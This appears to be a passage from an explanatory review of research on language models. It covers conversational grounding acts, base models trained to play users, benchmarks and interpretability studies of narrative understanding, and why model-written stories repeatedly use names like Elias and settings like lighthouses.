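Some conversational habits may get worse during post-training. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues studied three "grounding acts" that help speakers build common ground: clarification questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other person has said.

"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" used real conversations between English teachers and students, people in distress and their supporters, and persuaders and potential donors. At each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, a model was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the real and generated messages, such as asking for clarification or acknowledging what the other person said. On average, messages from GPT-3.5 were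 77.5% less likely than the human messages to contain a grounding act.

The next table shows the share of messages containing each act in the emotional support conversations. Shaikh and colleagues put the open model Mistral 7B through two stages of post-training to find out which stage caused the gap.

| Writer of the message | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification question |
|---|---|---|---|
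| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral after instruction tuning | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

These figures for Mistral don't support the researchers' conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts. The three acts together rose from 32.6% of its messages to 36.0%, because acknowledgements rose more than follow-up questions fell.

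The timing of the acts did get worse. The researchers measured how often the model used an act at the same points as people did, corrected for chance. This agreement fell steadily for all three acts over ten checkpoints of preference training, but showed no trend over ten checkpoints of instruction tuning. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, the number of acts fell and the agreement dropped by about 40%.

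The preference data may explain this. In the collection used for Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected responses contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Someone comparing two replies to a single message may well prefer the one that answers immediately. In a longer conversation, a quick question could prevent several useless turns, but the comparison doesn't include those turns.

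Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show empathy raised its follow-up questions to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, but they still often came at the wrong points. Its few clarification questions matched the human ones slightly less often than chance would predict. The model could produce the right kind of question on request but was poor at judging when to ask it.

These experiments don't show whether Mistral learned the skill during pretraining, because the researchers tested the model only after instruction tuning had begun. If pretraining did teach the skill, better preference data might be enough to preserve it; otherwise, developers would have to teach it.

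One of Willison's exchanges with Talkie shows what can happen without such a check. He asked it for an SVG (a kind of computer drawing) of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that somebody had generated one in 1860 and described how the bird sat on the saddle. A person from 1930 would presumably have asked what an SVG was. Talkie had learned to write confident answers, whether from its old reference books or from modern chatbots.

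### Playing the other person

A base model is trained on both sides of conversations, so in principle it should be able to continue either. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues tested the user's side by training Llama base models on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the person's messages instead of the assistant's. They gave each model a short summary of what the user wanted and a special marker for ending the conversation.

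The table shows how well different versions of Llama 3 8B predicted users' messages in a separate collection of conversations. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Without the user's goal | With the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Assistant, prompted | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| Base model, trained as a user | 14.92 | 7.42 |

The prompted base model did worst, even though people wrote much of the text it had learned from. Post-training may have given the assistant an advantage by making it familiar with chat formats and typical requests. After training as a user, however, the base model was far ahead. The same training starting from the assistant gave a perplexity of 27.25, worse than either result for the trained base model.

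Training a model as an assistant therefore seems to make it harder for the model to learn the user's role. Naous and colleagues suspect this is because assistants learn from artificial data unlike what users write. They describe base models as neutral starting points that developers can train towards either role.

They also checked whether models stayed in the user's role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real person who needed help would seldom know the answer, so the test counted how often the simulated user avoided giving one. A second test measured whether models ended conversations where real users had, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed endings and early ones.

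| Simulated user | Stayed in the user's role | Ended at the right point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 80.2% | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B assistant, prompted | 63.3% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B base, trained as a user | 94.0% | 63.5 |

GPT-4o is the stronger assistant of the two OpenAI models but is worse at playing the user by both measures. All three assistants almost always kept the conversation going when a real user would have left. That habit suits an assistant, which usually shouldn't decide when the user is finished. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trained user model had seen many examples of conversations ending, while the assistants had only an instruction to end them. It also doesn't show what the base model could do before it was trained to play the user.

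GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the new trained user model did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conversation, in which users reveal what they want gradually and vary their wording. Some of the drop may have occurred because the problems were sometimes harder, since the trained model left out more of the information in the original tasks and often added demands that weren't in them.

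## How do models represent and follow stories?

Even fairly small base models usually pick the sensible ending for a four-sentence story, and one recent assistant correctly answers roughly three quarters of questions about whole novels. These scores don't show how a model reaches its answers, so researchers have begun looking for the parts of a network that respond to stories. They have found some in base models, but it is less clear whether these parts track events or mainly respond to the style of narrative prose.

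### Short tests and their shortcuts

In the Story Cloze test, a model reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. Here is an invented example:

> Anna had promised to bring a cake to the fair. On Friday evening she put it in the oven. Then her sister rang, and they talked for two hours. When Anna came back, the kitchen was full of smoke.

The endings are "She bought a cake from the baker the next morning" and "She proudly carried her beautiful cake to the fair." A model passes if it gives the first ending a higher probability per token.

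LAMBADA, the last-word test mentioned earlier, uses passages whose final word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. If Anna's story ended "At the fair she had to explain what had happened to the ___", the answer would be "cake".

A model can get both answers right without following what happened. "Cake" already appears in the story, so repeating a prominent noun may be enough for LAMBADA. In the Story Cloze item, smoke has unpleasant associations, so a model could reject the cheerful ending just because its mood doesn't fit. It might prefer the first ending without seeing the story at all, if people write about buying cakes more often than about carrying them proudly.

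Researchers can detect that last shortcut by scoring the endings without the story. To rule out matching by mood, they would have to change the story. For example, if Anna takes the cake out before her sister rings and the smoke comes from a neighbour's bonfire, there is still smoke in the story, but the proud ending is now the better one.

Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Story Cloze does not cover the core aspects of narrative structure. Its four-sentence setups leave little room for a subplot or a delayed revelation. Even small models from 2024 also score high. On the English items, the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B get 82.7% and 85.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is still useful for measuring damage to a small model, but it is of little use for assessing what the best current models can do.

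### Questions about whole novels

Questions that a model can't answer from memory are hard to find for book-length tests. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, using passages from the books and plot summaries from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. They then discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. This step removed most of the questions, and only 1,124 passed all the checks. No model scored above 11.7% on these without the text.

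In one study, the 2025 models did better when given the whole novel than when a search program fetched passages for them, provided the novel fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Giving them the whole novel had an average advantage of 4.4 percentage points over repeated searches and 10.9 over a single search.

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on 4,708 questions from four sets, including a few questions from SagaScale. Some models had the whole book in their context, while others searched it and could take notes as they went.

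| Model | Method | LiteraryQA | NovelHopQA | NovelQA | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | whole book | 76.6% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | whole book | 51.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | search and notes | 71.2% | 43.4% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | search and notes | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | search and notes | 35.2% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
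| Qwen3 8B, trained for the task | search and notes | 70.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

GLM-5.3, a leading open model, still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong with the whole book in its context. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough because the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on at most 100 questions per set, and its context window was less than a quarter as long. They did not test newer commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra.

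GPT-5.5's score fell from 56.7% to 13.1% when only the method changed, so the drop can hardly be a loss of understanding. The model never used the note-taking tool in the researchers' test. The small Qwen model gained 31 points from training in how to search, take notes and answer. It also gained 25 points on NovelQA, which the researchers had kept out of training. Before this training, the Qwen model could probably understand many of the relevant passages but failed to find them or keep track of what it had found.

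The trained Qwen model never had more than 20,000 tokens in its context, while 90% of the books are longer than 51,000 tokens. So a model can answer many of these questions by collecting a few passages, without following the story from beginning to end.

A summary is a better test than factual questions of how a model interprets a whole book, because it shows which parts the model emphasizes. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared 150 plot summaries from Wikipedia with summaries of the same novels by nine language models. The models' summaries differed systematically from the human ones in style and in which parts of the novel they drew on, though a different emphasis isn't necessarily a mistake.

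### What the tests leave out

*NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists fifty aspects of narrative understanding that a complete set of tests would cover. It groups them under twelve features, such as plot, time and perspective, and four dimensions. Three of the dimensions, story, discourse and narration, broadly match the earlier distinction between events, their telling and the act of narrating, though narration here also includes style. The fourth, situatedness, covers the story's real-world context, including its genre and the author's purpose.

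They found 78 existing benchmarks, but only 39 had data that others could use. They estimate that these cover about 27% of the list. Nineteen concern the story itself, but only two concern narration. None of the usable benchmarks tests events or style directly. All but two assume a single correct answer, which suits factual questions such as "Who burnt the cake?" much better than interpretive ones such as "Is the narrator sorry for her?"

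*NarraBench* gives sample scores for only three small open models on seven tests, so it doesn't show how well the best current models perform. The average scores range from 26.5% to 37.3%. One model scored 100% on a test of emotions and 0% on two others, which looks more like trouble with answer formats than real differences in ability.

### Finding components that respond to stories

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for narrative components in three base models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They examined attention heads, which move information between tokens, as well as individual neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, which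 often responds to a narrower range of text than a single neuron does.

The experiment had five steps:

1. Three language models rated 13,530 short passages, from fairy tales and memoirs to contracts and court decisions. They gave each passage 1 to 5 points for agency (how far it centres on one or two characters), event sequencing and world building. The average of the three is the passage's narrativity.
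2. The researchers ran the passages through each base model and recorded the average activity of every component.
3. They selected components whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama, these were 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features, about 0.1% of all its features.
4. They switched off each set as a whole and measured how much the loss rose on 394 other passages, which people had rated.
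5. They calculated the correlation between that rise and the passages' narrativity, then did the same for ten random sets of equal size.

To switch off features, they subtracted the features' contributions from the activations x at each token:

x′ = x − Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is how active it is. The rest of the activation is unchanged. The table shows the correlations from the last step.

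| Components switched off | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Random features | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Selected neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Random neurons | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Selected heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Random heads | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Without the selected features or neurons, the models' predictions worsened more for stories than for contracts. The result for attention heads is weak, and only two heads in GPT-2 met the threshold.

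The random sets are a fairly weak control. Most features are inactive on any given passage, so switching off a random set may remove very little. A stricter control would switch off equally active features whose activity is unrelated to narrativity.

Some of the selected features may also respond to style. Nearly all of them have automatically written descriptions, and one Gemma feature, whose activity correlates with narrativity at 0.86, is described as "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories probably have shorter sentences than contracts, so a feature that responds to full stops would be more active on stories whether or not they describe events. These descriptions are often unreliable, but they are still a reason for caution.

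### Effects on writing and on choosing an ending

Liu and colleagues next had Gemma and Llama respond to 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topic. Switching off the selected features lowered the average rating for agency by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, and lowered the ratings for event sequencing and world building by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Switching off random sets of features lowered the agency rating by 0.36 points in Gemma and 0.06 in Llama.

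The selected sets also led to more repetitive or nearly empty responses: about 13% in Gemma and 14% in Llama, compared with 2% and 8% in the intact models. Narrativity still dropped when the researchers excluded these responses.

The next table shows how the same intervention changed scores on existing tests. Each figure is the change in accuracy from switching off the selected features, minus the change from switching off random ones, in percentage points.

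| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Story Cloze, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Story Cloze, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Story Cloze, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA (questions about personal blog stories) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| FaithDial (replies faithful to a source) | −2.0 | −0.7 |
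| BEGIN (replies supported by a source) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The clearest result is on the English Story Cloze, where Gemma's score fell from 82.7% to 71.1% and Llama's from 85.0% to 77.9%. Gemma kept about 65% of its lead over guessing and Llama about 80%, so the selected features contribute to the choice of ending, but most of the ability remains without them.

The science questions in OpenBookQA are a useful control for general damage, but the researchers scored them by comparing the probabilities of only the answer letters, whereas for Story Cloze they compared the probabilities of whole sentences of narrative prose. A model that has become worse at predicting narrative prose could therefore do worse on Story Cloze even if it can still infer what happened next. CosmosQA is the fairer comparison because it also uses answer letters, and the drop there is much smaller.

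Gemma's results in Russian, Chinese and Hindi are evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. The researchers selected the features using only English passages, so features that respond only to English phrasing should not matter in Hindi. In Llama, though, the effect was clear only in English.

The hallucination tests are based on a theory that a language model's false statements are a kind of storytelling that fills gaps in what it has learned. If so, switching off narrative features should make false answers less probable. It did on TruthfulQA, though Gemma's original score of 25.0% was barely above the 22.6% expected from guessing. On FaithDial, Gemma got worse, and neither model changed reliably on BEGIN. These tests compare the probabilities of prewritten answers, so the improvement on TruthfulQA doesn't show that the models would produce fewer false statements when generating text.

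### The partial match with narrative theory

The three ratings come from the narratologist David Herman, who describes narrative in terms of agents' experience, events in time and an imaginable world. To test whether the models make the same distinctions, Liu and colleagues grouped the features by the rating each correlated with most strongly and switched off one group at a time. The table shows the effect on Llama's stories.

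| Group switched off | Agency rating | Event rating | World rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event features | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World features | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Switching off the agency features harmed event sequencing more than switching off the event features did. Switching off the world features had little effect on anything. In Llama, the three groups contain about the same number of features, so group size can't explain the difference.

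When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama model wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without its agency features, it explained that bicycle repair requires patience. The researchers conclude that the models' implicit theory of narrative is centred on characters. The ratings may exaggerate the importance of characters, because the judges' instructions define both events and world partly through characters' actions. A text without characters is therefore likely to score lower on all three ratings.

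### Noticing a contradiction

Following a story includes noticing when something in it can't be right. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. The two stories in a pair are identical except for one passage near the middle. In one version, for instance, Mary is a strict vegetarian, which conflicts with her ordering a cheeseburger later. In the other version, nothing conflicts with her order.

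The researchers tried to tell the two versions apart by training probes on activations at the end of the contradicting sentence and at the end of the story, measuring the sentence's surprisal, and asking the models how coherent the story was. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. All six models had gone through post-training.

| Model | Probe at the sentence | Probe at the end | Surprisal of the sentence | Model's own judgement |
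|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama 8B, reasoning version | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% |

The models' activations and probabilities mostly distinguished coherent stories from incoherent ones better than the models' answers did, the same gap that Hu and Levy found for grammar. On a scale of 1 to 7, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. However, the comparison favored the probes and surprisal scores, because the researchers had already located the sentence that mattered, while a model rating the whole story has to find it.

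A probe that scores well may be detecting unexpected events rather than contradictions. A cheeseburger order after a passage about vegetarianism is both, but good stories contain many events that are unexpected but possible. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their stories can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test this by adding a third version in which Mary orders the cheeseburger for her brother, which is unexpected but doesn't contradict the passage.

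They also conclude that models respond more strongly when an event violates its setting, such as someone wearing old jeans in a formal restaurant, than when a character violates a trait. Part of their evidence is that perplexity rises more for settings. For Llama 3.1 70B, on the original stories, it rises from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings and from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits. But perplexity nearly doubles in both cases, so surprisal rises by about one bit per token in each. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the proportional rise is larger for traits. The probes were also more accurate for settings, which is better evidence, though it comes from only 10 stories about settings and 15 about traits.

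Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning models sometimes treated harmless details as contradictions, such as a man exercising before and after his walks. *Think Before you Write* (2026) reports that models' built-in reasoning also made their descriptions of book characters less faithful to the text, while reasoning organised around specific questions and answers about the character improved the descriptions.

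### Keeping track of characters and their beliefs

The probes may have been less accurate at the end of the story because the information about the contradiction remained at the earlier sentence, where later parts of the network could still retrieve it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that models do something similar when they track characters.

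Researchers tested post-trained models with 14 to 405 billion parameters on stories that follow a simple pattern. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if asked what Bob believes it contains.

They worked out the mechanism by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose that in a second story Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the answer in this story and put them in the same place in Bob and Carla's original story. With Llama 3 70B, the result depended on the layer:

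- In the last part of the network, after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". By then the activations contained the answer itself.
- Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The activations at this stage evidently contained only a pointer to the first drink mentioned, and in the original story that was Bob's beer.

The change to "beer" is strong evidence, because copying a word from the second story could not have produced it. The model marks characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance and stores these markers together at the word for the drink. To answer a question, it uses the markers for the character and object to find the right drink, then retrieves that word. If the story adds that Bob can see Carla, the model uses another marker to include her actions in his beliefs.

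This is a record of who did what, not just an association between words that often occur together. But each experiment used 80 examples, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results show how the method works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds. Novelists also rarely state who can see whom, so readers have to work it out from closed doors and overheard conversations.

### What this shows about pretraining

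The three models in the study of narrative components were not trained as assistants, so their story-related features and neurons must come from pretraining. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its features and neurons can't come from modern chatbot text. The experiments on belief tracking and contradiction detection used only post-trained models, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

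The correlation for GPT-2's features is nearly as high as for Llama's, but Liu and colleagues left GPT-2 out of the story tests because it scored close to chance. A model can evidently have components that help it predict narrative prose even if it can't choose a sensible ending for a story.

Learning to predict can, in principle, teach a network to track a changing situation. De Langis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never showed it the board, but probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. Othello is easier to track than fiction, though, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a story leaves most of its world unstated.

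None of these experiments varied the pretraining text, so they can't show which kinds of text the narrative components come from. The closest evidence is a 2023 study by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, cited by de Langis and colleagues, in which only models pretrained on computer code as well as ordinary text could reliably track objects as their states changed. Code could plausibly teach this skill, since anyone reading a program has to follow the changing values of its variables. Researchers would have to run a data ablation on code to confirm this.

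## Why do stories written by language models resemble one another?

Stories from different language models share names, settings and plots far more than stories by different people do. Post-training seems to be the main cause, because base models write much more varied stories than the assistants built from them. Some of that variety isn't useful, since base models often wander off topic. The make-up of the pretraining corpus and the way software picks each word explain less of the pattern, though both may still contribute.

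### Recurring names, settings and plots

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent 5,000 requests such as "Write a story" to each of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo reasoning model. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

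The most common name was Elias in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. The prompts left everything open, so these figures describe what the models write by default, not everything they can write. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour in larger models and with more detailed prompts, but don't give figures for either.

Plots and endings recur too. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the titles, genres and opening situations of recent films, with the names changed, and had it write synopses. Trained annotators classified 440 human and GPT-4 synopses by how the main character's fortunes change.

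| Story arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, recovery and final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's synopses followed the arc most common in human stories, in which a character gets into trouble and then out of it. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did, which left less room for tension to build. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Chinese models, which continued the openings of novels with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

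Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, looked for repetition in smaller plot elements. They had GPT-4 continue the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station and the policeman tells him to give it up. None of the 100 continuations had anything like Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery is a landmark in 16.

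### Measuring repetition

A simple measure of repetition is the chance that two randomly chosen items are the same. If choice i occurs cᵢ times among N items, that chance is

S = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For the Kafka continuations, suppose that the 50 and the 18 don't overlap and that the other 32 all differ. Then S = (50 × 49 + 18 × 17) / (100 × 99), or about 0.28. Two continuations picked at random would give the same direction at least 28% of the time.

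In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) applied this measure to character names in stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. The average was 7.3%, which is what a writer would get by choosing at random from about 14 names. Banning the most familiar names made the models repeat new ones.

In another method, which worked much better, each model wrote a story with blanks for the names, proposed several sets of names and stated a probability for each set. Software then drew one set at random. This alone cut repetition by 89%, and penalising names from earlier stories brought the average down to 0.4%. The models can evidently produce many more names than they normally use.

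### Comparing models with people

Xu and colleagues found that models' continuations rarely reproduced plot elements from human stories. But they didn't compare the human stories with one another, so their result doesn't show how much people repeat each other.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared short human stories written for 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum with stories that ten models wrote for the same prompts. For each story, an automatic method judged which of two others was more similar in themes, actions and outcomes. This method agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

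When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the original story, the method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the original and one candidate were both written by people, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This makes sense if human stories vary widely and models write near the middle of that range, just as a town's central square is closer to most houses than a randomly chosen house is.

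Stories written by a language model resemble one another more than human stories do partly because the human stories come from many people, while the model's come from one model given the same instructions every time. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that giving a model a different author biography for each story lowered the average similarity between stories from 0.682 to 0.580, but the stories still did not match the full range of human fiction in the same genre.

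### Three explanations and their predictions

Language models might write similar stories because the stories in their pretraining text are similar, because software favours the most likely words during generation, or because post-training narrows the range of stories a model writes. These causes can act together, but each should lead to a different result when researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version.

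| Proposed cause | Base model compared with post-trained model | Effect of more random word choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text over-represents some stories | Both repeat the same elements | Small |
| Software favours likely words | Both repeat themselves under the same settings | Large for both |
| Post-training narrows the range | The base model is much more varied | Small after post-training |

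### How common the stories are in the training text

Hamilton and Mimno found that the recurring words were rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data, even in the part a classifier had labelled as fiction. This suggests that the resemblance doesn't come from too much of one kind of story in the corpus, although a corpus could well have that imbalance because narrative is unevenly spread across pretraining sources. The table gives occurrences per million words.

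| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

"Elias" was about 600 times as common in the generated stories as in the pretraining fiction. A model that reproduced the overall frequency of names in web fiction would hardly ever use it.

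Pretraining teaches a model what follows a particular context, however, so overall frequency isn't quite the right comparison. Perhaps few web pages contain a request to "write a story" followed by a story, and many of those that do are copies of chatbot conversations. Elias could be common on those pages and still rare in the corpus as a whole. Olmo 3's midtraining, which included instruction data, could also have contributed. Hamilton and Mimno give no separate figures for midtraining, and they did not sample stories from the base model, which would have been the most direct test.

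The similarity among GPT-4's film synopses may have more than one cause. The arc GPT-4 used most was also the most common in the human synopses, so it may have learned the arc from human writing. But the two unhappy arcs in the table made up 23.9% of the human synopses and only 3.0% of GPT-4's. Unless unhappy endings are much rarer in its training text than in recent films, something else must have reduced them. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the model more positive, but they did not test this.

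### How software picks the words

A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly software favours likely tokens when it picks one using a model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the hero's name a 60% chance of being Elias, 30% of being Tom and 10% of being Jack. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these numbers and rescales them, which gives Elias a 78% chance and Jack only 2%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If Elias still dominates then, and nothing else restricts word choice, the cause is the model's own probabilities.

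Xu and colleagues generated their stories at a temperature of 1. But to score how often plot elements recurred, they used continuations generated with an added restriction, top-p, which limited the model at each step to the most likely tokens making up half of the total probability. This restriction may have caused some of the repetition they measured.

Thennal and Hatzel tested the effect of temperature on three post-training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. After instruction tuning alone, the model's stories became less alike as the temperature rose. The share of comparisons in which a story's closest match was another story from the same model fell from 99.2% at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9% at 1.0. After preference training, temperature made little difference. Temperature therefore matters mainly while the model still gives several different stories a reasonable probability.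 The researchers left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories of the required length.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base version of the same Olmo model. They sampled 16 responses from each version to each creative writing prompt, using the same settings. They calculated the effective number of different responses, which would be 1 if all 16 had the same meaning and 16 if they had nothing in common. This number was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 after either of two full courses of post-training.

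The post-trained models' stories became more alike in meaning, although their wording became more varied. Counting only different words would not have revealed this growing similarity.

A language model used as a judge rated the post-trained stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the base model's variety probably came from responses that ignored the prompt or were incoherent. Karouzos and colleagues could discard wrong answers in mathematics and code and measure the variety of the rest, but they could not do the same for stories, which have no correct answers.

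Reinforcement learning does not always make a model's stories less varied. When developers applied it directly to the base model, without example conversations or preference pairs, the model kept almost all its variety in creative writing. But none of the rewards was for good stories, and the trained model's stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so the result does not show that a model can get better at storytelling while keeping its variety.

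In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by having a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories written by people. They used over 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker* and smaller sets from less selective sources. The table shows how much the continuations of the *New Yorker* stories varied in style.

| Version of the model | Variation across different stories (people = 1) | Variation across continuations of the same opening (base model = 1) |
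|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1.00 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After preference training | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

In the first column, most of the narrowing seems to come from instruction tuning, but some of the drop may come from a change of prompt. The base model received only the opening of each story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. The fall after preference training is better evidence that training narrows the stories, because the prompt stayed the same. In the second column, preference training roughly halved the variation.

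Post-training also made the model's style vary less with the source of the story it was continuing. Human authors in *The New Yorker* wrote very differently from those on a public story site, but the post-trained model continued stories from both in nearly the same style.

The base model also differed from human writing. The researchers' classifier found conflict in about 47% of the base model's sentences, compared with 20% in the human continuations and 7.5% after full post-training. In three other model families, post-training also reduced conflict, surprise and curiosity. Their combined share fell from 55–68% to 33–39%, not far below the human level of 41%. The narrowing therefore seems general, but OLMo may be an extreme case.

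Both studies suggest that post-training is the main cause of the general loss of variety. Neither counted how often lighthouses or characters called Elias appear, so the origin of those details is less certain.

### How a slight preference can take over

Only 3.8% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of Hamilton and Mimno's eleven words. The share is 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. All of these are far below the rate in generated stories.

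The mathematics of preference training shows how a small advantage can become a large one. In theory, direct preference optimisation moves a model towards these probabilities:

new(y) = old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the strength of story y in the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 2% of a model's stories are about lighthouses, and that judges prefer a lighthouse story to any other 62% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 0.5 in strength. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of a lighthouse story by e⁵, or about 148, and the share of lighthouse stories rises to 75%.

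These numbers are invented, and real training usually stops short of the theoretical result, but the example shows that a story can come to dominate without being common in the training data if judges like it slightly more than the alternatives. Hamilton and Mimno counted the recurring words only in the preferred response of each pair. Counting them in the rejected responses too would show whether the preference data favours lighthouses.

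Mozo Quesada and colleagues speculate that alignment steers models towards the safest stories, because many other stories in the post-training data contain adult content or copyrighted characters. They also suggest, drawing on earlier research, that human judges may prefer familiar text. Either explanation would give ordinary, inoffensive stories the kind of small advantage that the calculation requires.

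### Fine-tuning on authors' books

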